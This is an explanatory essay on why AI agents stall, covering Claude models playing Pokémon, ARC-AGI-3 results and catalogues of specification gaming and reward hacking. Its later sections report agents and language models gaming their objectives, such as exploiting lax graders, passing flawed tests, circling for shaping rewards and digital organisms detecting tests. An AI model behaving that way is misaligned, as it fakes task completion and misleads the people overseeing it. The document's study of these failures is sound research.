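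The notes matter because a model's context window, the text and images it can take in at once, is limited. Once older steps drop out of it, the model can use only what it wrote down about them. Viewers measure progress in reasoning steps, each of which is one round of observing, thinking and acting.

### Three stalls of Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, got further than earlier versions but stalled for long periods in several places, including a gym, a gang's hideout and an office building. (To say that it "believed" something means only that its reasoning or notes stated it.)

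The first of these three stalls was outside the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. A small tree blocks the way in, and the model already had a Pokémon that could cut it down. But it circled the top of the building for about four days and 8,000 steps, looking for an open path and sometimes trying to cut through the roof. Then it gave up and did something else. When it came back, more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. Viewers also saw it walk past the tree while looking for an open path, then spot it minutes later on the way back, when it had stopped looking for one.

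Meanwhile, the model had been in the criminal gang's hideout under Celadon City, where arrows on the floor send the player sliding across the room. At one spot, the only way forward was over two arrows pointing left, but the model believed, correctly, that the lift it needed was to the right. It came to this spot dozens of times over about 9,000 steps and seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. At one point it mistook a grey wall for the lift.

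The longest of the three stalls was in Silph Co., a multi-story office building where the player needs a key card lying on the ground. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless. It searched the floors repeatedly for about 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to then. The card rarely came into view, and when it did, Opus 4.5 often dismissed it as an unimportant character, before eventually picking it up for no apparent reason.

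Only the hideout closely matches the grid with the wall, since the model had to go left to reach something on its right. At the gym, the model had everything it needed but overlooked the way in. In Silph Co., it had a wrong idea of what it was looking for, so it ruled out the right object whenever it saw it. No particular place attracted it there.

### Vision, memory and false notes

Goal fixation is one explanation for these stalls. Poor vision is another, and it certainly contributed, because Opus 4.5 often misread the game's coarse graphics. But the model found the same tree quickly on a later visit. In the hideout, viewers reported that it confused arrows with green boxes mainly when it was close to its goal, and could usually tell them apart elsewhere. This is the best evidence for fixation, but the model spent thousands of steps near that goal, so viewers had far more chances to see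 mistakes there. Showing that the goal made its vision worse would require comparing its mistakes per step near the goal and elsewhere.

Viewers disagree about what the models could see. In Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. One viewer says that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could not see the switches. Another says that Opus 4.6 noticed the odd-looking tile and sometimes suggested that it was a switch, but often dismissed it as decoration.

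Lost memory can produce behaviour that looks just like fixation. Suppose a model starts out 80 percent sure that the way forward is on the right, and that if it is, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding it. After 20 failed attempts, it should be only about 33 percent sure and should try something else. If it remembers only the last two attempts, it will still be about 76 percent sure. A viewer would call it stubborn, but it would be reasoning correctly from the little it remembered. (The numbers are invented.)

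False notes are another possible cause of stalling, even when a model has no goal in view. In an early test described in the same blog post, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It then relied on this note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until the blogger abandoned the run.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar trouble in early 2025, according to viewers who commented on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025). Its first run ended after its notes filled with false statements and it could not stop exploring the southern wall of Cerulean City. In its second run, it had to go through the cave of Mt. Moon to reach that city. The roads on both sides of the mountain are called Route 4, and the model concluded that it could reach the city from the near side without crossing the cave. Whenever it happened to make good progress through the cave,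 it deliberately let its whole party faint, which returned it to the near side. There it resumed searching for a path that didn't exist. It got through after about 69 hours. One commenter credits its escape to a second copy of Claude, which had pointed out the loop.

Another commenter called this strategy a classic case of hill-climbing that gets stuck. The comparison is loose, because this model had no score to maximize and correcting one sentence in its notes could have freed it.

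The notes also affected where the model explored. A viewer noticed that it favoured places its notes mentioned often. On one occasion, it reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then turned back to check one it had seen hundreds of times. Go-Explore instead prefers cells it has seldom visited.

In a comment on Bradshaw's post, Sam Marks suggested separating the model's weaknesses into vision, memory and executive function (the ability to manage its own goals and plans). He guessed that executive function was not the main problem, and noted that people get stuck on trivial obstacles too. When he was eight or nine, he couldn't find the way out of the game's first room.

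The rest of the Opus 4.5 run partly supports him. Its longest stall, about 112,000 steps, was in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. The model could not work out which switch affected which barrier, and it kept writing mistakes in its notes. That looks like a failure of memory and reasoning, with no sign that a visible goal misled it. The model spent about 17,000 steps on the gym and the arrows combined, where fixation is most plausible, or roughly 7 percent of the 230,000 steps the run had reached.

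### An experiment that could separate the causes

An emulator can save the game at any point, so an experimenter could start the same model many times from the spot beside the two arrows and change one thing in each set of runs.

| Change | Cause it tests | Result that would support this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a written list of the tiles nearby | Poor vision | The model takes the arrows |
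| Add a record of every earlier attempt | Lost memory | The model soon stops trying to go right |
| Delete the notes | False notes | The model explores in other directions |
| Say that the goal is on the left, or give no goal | Goal fixation | The model notices the arrows much more often |

The last comparison is the most informative because the picture stays the same. If the model misses the arrows equally often whatever its goal, the goal is not causing the misses. The causes may also combine. For example, an expectation might determine what the model sees only when the picture is unclear, so the experimenter should also test several changes together.

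Such an experiment would cost much less than a full game. The blogger paid an average of 3.7 cents per turn for a recent model, so 100 runs of 50 turns would cost about $185.

### What giving up sooner gained and cost

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but then spent months on the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 solved them and finished the game in May 2026. Viewers reported that it could see the switches and was less likely to mistake something near its goal for the goal itself. It also quickly noticed when an approach was failing and tried another.

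This helped the model within a puzzle, but the model also abandoned puzzles it could have solved by continuing. When it had difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to fetch a move that lights up caves. A human player needs the light, but the model didn't, because the harness already marked which squares it could walk on. The model also went back and forth between several dungeons, solving a little of each and spending many steps on travel.

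Leaving helped Opus 4.5 at Erika's gym, where it saw the tree after coming back. Leaving also helps when the player needs something from elsewhere, as with the key and the locked door. In a self-contained puzzle, leaving only adds travel and may undo progress. A model that gives up after a fixed number of failures will therefore leave some places too early and others too late, unless it can tell what kind of obstacle it faces.

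Besides better vision and less fixation, changes to the harness may have helped Opus 4.7 succeed. The new harness let the model zoom in on the screen, store screenshots and press more buttons in one step, while earlier changes had removed the critic and some hints. Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky to throw away the item that teaches Dig, because earlier versions had used that move to escape from caves when they were stuck, and leaving reset the puzzles inside. Nobody appears to have run the older models with the new harness, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

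GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game, in 9,454 reasoning steps and 108 hours. Its harness drew a small map that filled in as the model explored, and its instructions were to explore almost everything first. This resembles a novelty reward, but it works through instructions and does not change the model's weights. It should reduce fixation, because a model that has to visit every corner will try the left side even if it believes its goal is on the right. The map should also help with lost memory by showing which corners the model has missed.

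The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first completed run of Pokémon Blue took 106,505 steps and 813 hours, but that run involved a different model, game and harness. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to all such comparisons. It reports that GPT-5 finished a game in 6,470 steps, fewer than Opus 4.5 spent walking around one gym, but nobody can tell from such results how much the model contributed and how much the harness did.

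### Several models in one harness

To make results comparable, Karten and colleagues held a competition in 2025 on the first part of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader. They divided the route into 15 milestones. They also tested five leading models in their own harness, which had tools for finding paths, a record of the plan, and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and checking progress. The game kept running while a model thought, so slow reasoning used up time.

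| Player | Time to beat the first gym (hours:minutes) |
| --- | --- |
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Competition winner, scripts from a language model refined by reinforcement learning | 0:40 |
| Average human player | 1:22 |
| Fastest entry that relied on a language model and a harness | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness, average | about 2:24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness, range | 6:25 to 20:45 |

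Six of the 22 teams completed the route. The winning team had a language model split the task into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and used reinforcement learning to make them play faster.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and game. So a model that spends 8,000 or 50,000 steps in one place on a livestream might have taken far fewer in another run.

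Karten and colleagues also describe how different families of models get stuck. Claude models followed false information in their context for long periods. Gemini models alternated between contradictory goals, and GPT models kept to poor plans for hours or days. Qwen models repeatedly checked the same calculations during battles. The GPT pattern is the closest to fixation, while the Claude pattern suggests that false notes are the problem. The descriptions are brief and include no counts, so they suggest what to test but do not show how common each failure is.

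Without a harness, the models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions, or got stuck in dialogue. The paper concludes that a harness is necessary for any progress.

### Playing from screenshots alone

Later models need much less help. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it showed the model playing Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from start to finish using only screenshots, without maps, navigation tools or extra information from the game. Anthropic says earlier Claude models struggled with FireRed even with more help from the harness.

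The announcement gives no number of steps or attempts, so it shows that Fable 5 can finish the game but not how often it stalls. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an attempt to check the claim with a small custom harness. The harness sent the model a screenshot and the model's own notes at each turn, and every 20 turns it replaced the history with a summary the model had written. The model could only press buttons and rewrite its notes. Because of the earlier accident with the false note, its instructions were to treat its notes as guesses and to test any claim that it was stuck.

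Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It still walked into walls it should have remembered and took unnecessary detours, but it recovered. On the first route it bumped into a ledge, searched along it for a gap, and wrote down that ledges can be crossed only downwards, and ledges did not delay it again. The run ended at 2,000 turns, before Mt. Moon and the other places where earlier models had stalled for longest, so it is good evidence only about the opening of the game.

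The log also showed that the model was following a memorised route. It had been instructed not to rely on what it knew about Pokémon, but 141 turns before the game first mentioned the professor's parcel, it had already written in its notes which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. A memorised route can prevent fixation by taking a model through a detour that it would not have found by exploring. But if the model remembers the goal and not the way there, or misremembers a detail, the same knowledge can worsen fixation, because the model starts with a confident expectation and needs evidence from the screen to abandon it.

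### Games that never state their goal

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, removes this knowledge. The games use no words or familiar symbols and are meant to resemble no existing game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action. It is told to win, but has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. It therefore starts with no visible goal to fix on, though it can still adopt a wrong one.

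Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how efficiently the agent completes them. If a fairly efficient human needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that takes five times as many scores 4 percent, at which point the test ends. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total, so an agent that completes only that level, at the slowest permitted pace, scores about 0.3 percent for the game.

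This scoring penalizes exploration, so an agent that followed the instruction given to GPT-5.1 and explored everything first might complete every level and still score poorly. An earlier version of the benchmark was more lenient. It ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A single game could last up to 96,000 steps.

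When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. At least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it fully. Opus 4.7, which finished Pokémon Red in May, scored 0.18 percent. Evidently, finishing a famous game in tens of thousands of steps doesn't reliably predict how quickly a model can work out the aim of an unfamiliar one.

The foundation's tests with harnesses show that a score of zero can have different causes. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness built by outside researchers, so it must have been able to read the screen and choose suitable actions once it had the right strategy. In another game, it scored 0.0 percent with and without that harness. The foundation takes this as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and keeps their results off its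 official leaderboard. ARC Prize lists them separately on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with a warning that most of the scores are self-reported.

The clearest evidence about memory comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, so its low scores on the benchmark puzzled OpenAI. The score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings, so that the model kept its reasoning from earlier turns and the program condensed a long history instead of losing it. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

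The model had not changed, so it must already have had the vision and reasoning to solve that game. This makes lost memory a stronger explanation for stalls in general, including some that look like fixation. But it doesn't settle what happened in the gang's hideout, where Opus 4.5 had notes to rely on and a goal it could name. OpenAI was also testing its own model in its own harness.

Scores have risen quickly since then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000. ARC Prize tested it with a standard harness that lets a model select which notes to carry forward, so the gain since March may come partly from the harness. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent, but only with a special set-up called a provider adapter, and that the winner of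 the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 percent.

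## What catalogues of specification gaming explain

The Pokémon agent that kept losing and regaining health for reward was clearly gaming its specification, because it satisfied the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term applies less clearly to an agent standing at a maze wall. Researchers have collected dozens of examples of specification gaming, and some of the best known are hard to classify.

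### How the lists came about

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several lists of specification gaming examples into one public spreadsheet in April 2018. It began with 30 examples, and anyone could submit more. She includes behaviours that are clearly hacks and leaves out those that are only surprising or suboptimal. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as around 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an unofficial copy of the spreadsheet with entries from as late as 2021, is about the same length. The copy includes the bicycle agent that rode in circles and the bug that kept Go-Explore in the treasure room.

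*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures, selected from 90 received after a request on the field's mailing lists. Some are about fitness functions that did not measure what the experimenter wanted, and others are about creatures that exploited bugs. The rest are about solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature, which are not failures. About a dozen entries in Krakovna's list come from this paper, so adding the two totals would count those entries twice.

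One shared entry is about creatures that Karl Sims evolved in 1994. He built them from simulated blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. They grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to get further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring its movement.

The robots in Lehman and Stanley's walking experiment also fell over to gain distance, but falling was a local optimum there, since a robot that walked scored far more. This may also have been true for Sims's creatures. Lehman and colleagues explain that falling was simpler to evolve than active movement, but that doesn't show that a good walker would have scored lower. The same behaviour can therefore be an exploit in one experiment and a stall in another, depending on what else the fitness function would have rewarded.

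### The flipped Lego block

The Lego entry has the same ambiguity. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained an agent controlling a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added rewards for parts of the task. At each step, the agent could earn 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

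The designers assumed the brick could be high enough to earn the grasping reward only if the arm was holding it. But in one version the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent collected the reward by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was on the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

Popov and colleagues don't report which of the other rewards were active at the time, and the interpretation depends on this. If the agent was learning only to grasp, flipping the brick earned the full reward, and a better learner would have had no reason to stop. If stacking also paid 1 per step, then flipping, the best-known example of specification gaming, was a local optimum far from the best policy. An agent that flipped the brick at once and then waited would earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5. An agent that finished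 the stack at step 50 would earn 100 over the remaining steps, and one that finished at step 112 would still earn 38. (These calculations are the author's own and ignore discounting.)

Another failure from the same project is easier to classify. As at the wall, the agent had to accept a small loss before a larger gain. It held the brick but would not stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Each step in between gives 0.25 less than holding the brick, and each step with the bricks stacked gives 0.75 more, so one stacked step makes up for three steps in between.

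Popov and colleagues also changed where episodes began. With rewards for grasping and stacking only, an agent that always started with both bricks on the table slowly learned to grasp but not to stack. When some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper, some agents learned the whole task from the same rewards. When episodes began at points along a successful run, all the agents learned the task within a million steps from the reward for the finished stack alone. New starting points would not have helped if holding the brick had earned more reward than stacking it, so this is good evidence that poor exploration had kept the agents from learning to stack.

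### The boat that circled

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race as quickly as possible and gave it a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues say this happened because the shaping reward was not potential-based and so changed which policy was best.

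Adding a bonus for finishing may not fix such a reward. In an invented example, a boat gets 1 point for each block it hits, and by circling it can hit one every 3 seconds. The whole course has 30 blocks and takes 120 seconds, and the time limit is 300 seconds. Circling throughout scores 100, while circling for 180 seconds and then completing the course scores 60 + 30 = 90 plus the bonus. With any bonus above 10, the boat scores more by finishing, but it scores most by finishing at the last possible moment, although the designers wanted it to finish early. A more capable agent would find a tighter circle and time its finish better.

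### Goodhart's law

Lehman and colleagues compare such cases with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of success tends to become unreliable once there is pressure to maximise it. Several mechanisms can cause this, some more harmful than others.

The mildest problem is noise in the score. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate that scores 4 points above average will then, on average, be only 2 points above average in true quality. Choosing by score still finds better candidates, but they are less good than they look.

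A measure can also work over the usual range and fail at the extremes. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scored nearly ten times as well by evolving a heavy head on a long pole and flipping over, which swung the foot into the air.

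In other cases the agent raises the measure without getting closer to the goal. In ordinary play, a Pokémon party with a higher total level is usually stronger, but Whidden's agent raised the total by buying thousands of weak Magikarp.

Finally, whatever is being measured may adapt to the test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant in an isolated environment and removed any that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop replicating there. When he made the inputs look like normal ones, they evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed.

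Goodhart's law only partly explains why the agent stalls at the wall. Straight-line distance stops tracking progress in a dead end, but it matches the task again at zero, when the agent has reached the goal. In the tower and Magikarp examples, by contrast, the score can always rise without a real jump or a stronger party.

### When is a proxy hackable?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) formally define a proxy reward as unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return.

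Straight-line distance fails this test. Under a distance reward, an agent that always stops just short of the goal can score higher than one that reaches it in half its attempts, as the earlier comparison of two imperfect policies showed.

Nearly every proxy reward can be hacked if policies may act at random. An expected return is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often the agent collects each one, and small changes to a random policy can shift these weights. Unless every such shift moves the expected returns of two non-constant rewards in the same direction, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all such policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant or they are rescaled copies of each other, and a rescaled copy of the true reward is hardly a proxy. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable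 pairs always exist.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive. It asks for one that applies only to reasonable proxies, since nobody would be surprised that maximising the exact opposite of the true reward goes badly. It also asks for a threshold, so that a result which is merely less than ideal does not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives such a definition, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy r̃ must correlate with the true reward r under a reference policy π_ref, which could be the agent's policy before training. The proxy is then hackable if

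J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref),

where π* is the best policy under the proxy and J_r(π) is the expected true return of policy π.

Under this definition, a distance reward given at the end of each attempt is not hackable on the grid with the wall. The policy that maximises this reward walks round the wall and reaches the goal every time, so no reference policy can do better. The two definitions therefore differ on the disputed cases. The first covers every change that raises the proxy, including those an agent makes on its way into a dead end, while the second covers only the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. Even when a proxy is not hackable in the second sense, an agent trained on it can stall and do worse than it did before training.

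### Do stronger models game more?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that specification gaming should become a bigger problem as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. Recent tests of language models partly support this.

For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers would not want. In one, the model has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty, and the grading program checks only that an answer exists in the right format. In another, it writes code for a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output. All the leading models they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude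 Opus 4 least often.

They also compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of this reflects ability, since the models without this training had more trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

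Results differ on whether more capable models game their specifications more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites a report by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally gamed more, except for GPT models. The same was true on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, but on SpecBench more capable models generally gamed less. So there is good evidence that a particular kind of training increases gaming, but not that every improvement in ability does.

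These studies measure how often models game a task, but not how far a designer can optimize a given proxy before the true reward starts to fall.

### Two questions for each case

Two questions help to sort the cases: whether the agent can maximise the proxy without completing the task, and whether a better optimiser, one that found policies with a higher proxy return, would escape the stall. The answers below are the author's own judgements.

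| Case and proxy | Can the agent maximise it with the task undone? | Would a better optimiser escape? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze robots selected for distance to the goal | No | Yes |
| Walking robots selected for distance travelled | No | Yes |
| Novelty search in the maze with two walls removed | Yes | No |
| Point maze and ant maze, distance reward at the end | No | Yes |
| Copying pictures and block structures, number of errors | No | Yes |
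| Bicycle, reward for approaching the goal | Yes | No |
| Lava crossing, straight-line potential | No | Yes |
| Lava and wall crossings, bonus for approach only | Yes | No |
| Pokémon Red, ten times the reward for new squares | Over a few hundred steps, yes; over an episode, probably not | Only with a longer horizon |
| Pokémon Red, healing reward | Yes | No |
| NetHack, depth and kills | Probably not | Probably |
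| Television in the maze, prediction error | Yes, if the bonus is large enough | No |
| Moving between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, prediction error | Yes, if the bonus is large enough | No |
| Two mazes, novelty reward used up on the path between them | No, while part of a maze is unexplored | Yes |
| Lego, height of the brick | Yes if only grasping pays; no if stacking pays too | No in the first case, yes in the second |
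| CoastRunners, green blocks | Yes | No |
| Language models playing Pokémon | No proxy reward during play | Does not apply |

The second answer usually follows from the first, but not when two policies earn the same score. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. The tests for one sorting program checked only that its output was in order, so GenProg made it return an empty list. A proper repair would have earned the same perfect score, and a better optimiser might therefore find either one.

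The tenfold reward in Pokémon Red is a mixed case because the discount factor is part of the objective. An optimiser that improved only at maximising the discounted reward would keep wandering.

### Should a stall count as gaming?

The mazes answer no to the first question, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether their stalls are specification gaming.

Those who would include these cases can cite Krakovna and colleagues, who use "task specification" broadly enough to cover auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. On this view, a designer who adds a distance reward has specified that the agent should get closer at every opportunity, and the agent does so. The designer also created the problem by adding this reward, since a reward given only at the goal has no local optimum at the wall. A better policy exists under the same reward, but that matters little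 to someone who needs the task done if the agent never finds it.

But the same article attributes gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The agent that held on to its Lego brick had a reward that favoured stacking, but it needed better starting points. An agent at the wall doesn't satisfy even the literal objective, because it is still 3 squares from the goal and could have reached a distance of zero.

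The second side has the better argument, mainly because the two failures need different remedies. A stronger search would get the agent around the wall, but it would only make the boat better at circling. The first side is still right that the designer shares the blame. A shaping reward is meant to make a task easier to learn, so one that leads the agent into a dead end has failed, even if its maximum is in the right place.

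### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation is another failure that can occur when the reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a case where a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, so the system competently pursues the wrong goal.

In their example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, it shared the environment with an expert that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the expert. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this one too, although it could observe that its reward was now negative.

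The follower's reward described the task correctly throughout, as a distance reward does at the goal of a maze. But the follower had succeeded in training, while an agent stuck at a wall has never learned to succeed, so a designer can use the training record to distinguish the two failures. More training under the same conditions would not help the follower, because following the expert already earns the reward there. It would need to train on episodes in which the expert is wrong.

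The same thing can happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" A habit from earlier training could also mislead a language model that plays Pokémon, but nobody has shown that this caused the stalls at the gym or in the hideout. To show that, researchers would need to know which situations in training had made the habit useful.

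### What the lists leave out

The catalogues show that specification gaming happens with many algorithms and tasks, which helps designers see what could go wrong. They can't show how often it happens, because contributors send in cases they found surprising or funny, and nobody counts the experiments in which the reward worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues call their selection "greatest hits". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do give rates, but for settings they designed to offer an exploit, so these are not the rates for ordinary work.

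Details also change in retelling. Krakovna and colleagues write that the Lego agent was rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that a higher face earned more. Popov and colleagues describe a fixed reward for passing 3 centimetres, and the copy of the list also mentions a threshold. The difference affects which policy is best, because if the reward had grown with height, lifting the upside-down brick would have earned more than leaving it on the table.

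The catalogues probably under-represent stalls. Lehman and colleagues report that most unexpected results in their field went unpublished because researchers saw them as a frustrating distraction and fixed the bug or changed the experiment. Researchers are even less likely to record an agent that stops at a wall, because it looks undertrained, and Krakovna's criteria exclude results that are merely suboptimal. This is an inference, since none of these sources compares how many stalls occur with how many people report.

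Two entries illustrate the difference. Lehman and colleagues include a story from the video game NERO, in which players put up walls so that their evolving robots would learn to go round them. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug and let them walk straight up the walls. *Specification Gaming Examples* has an entry that may describe a stall. An agent in the game Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward, but even this behaviour was odd enough to notice.
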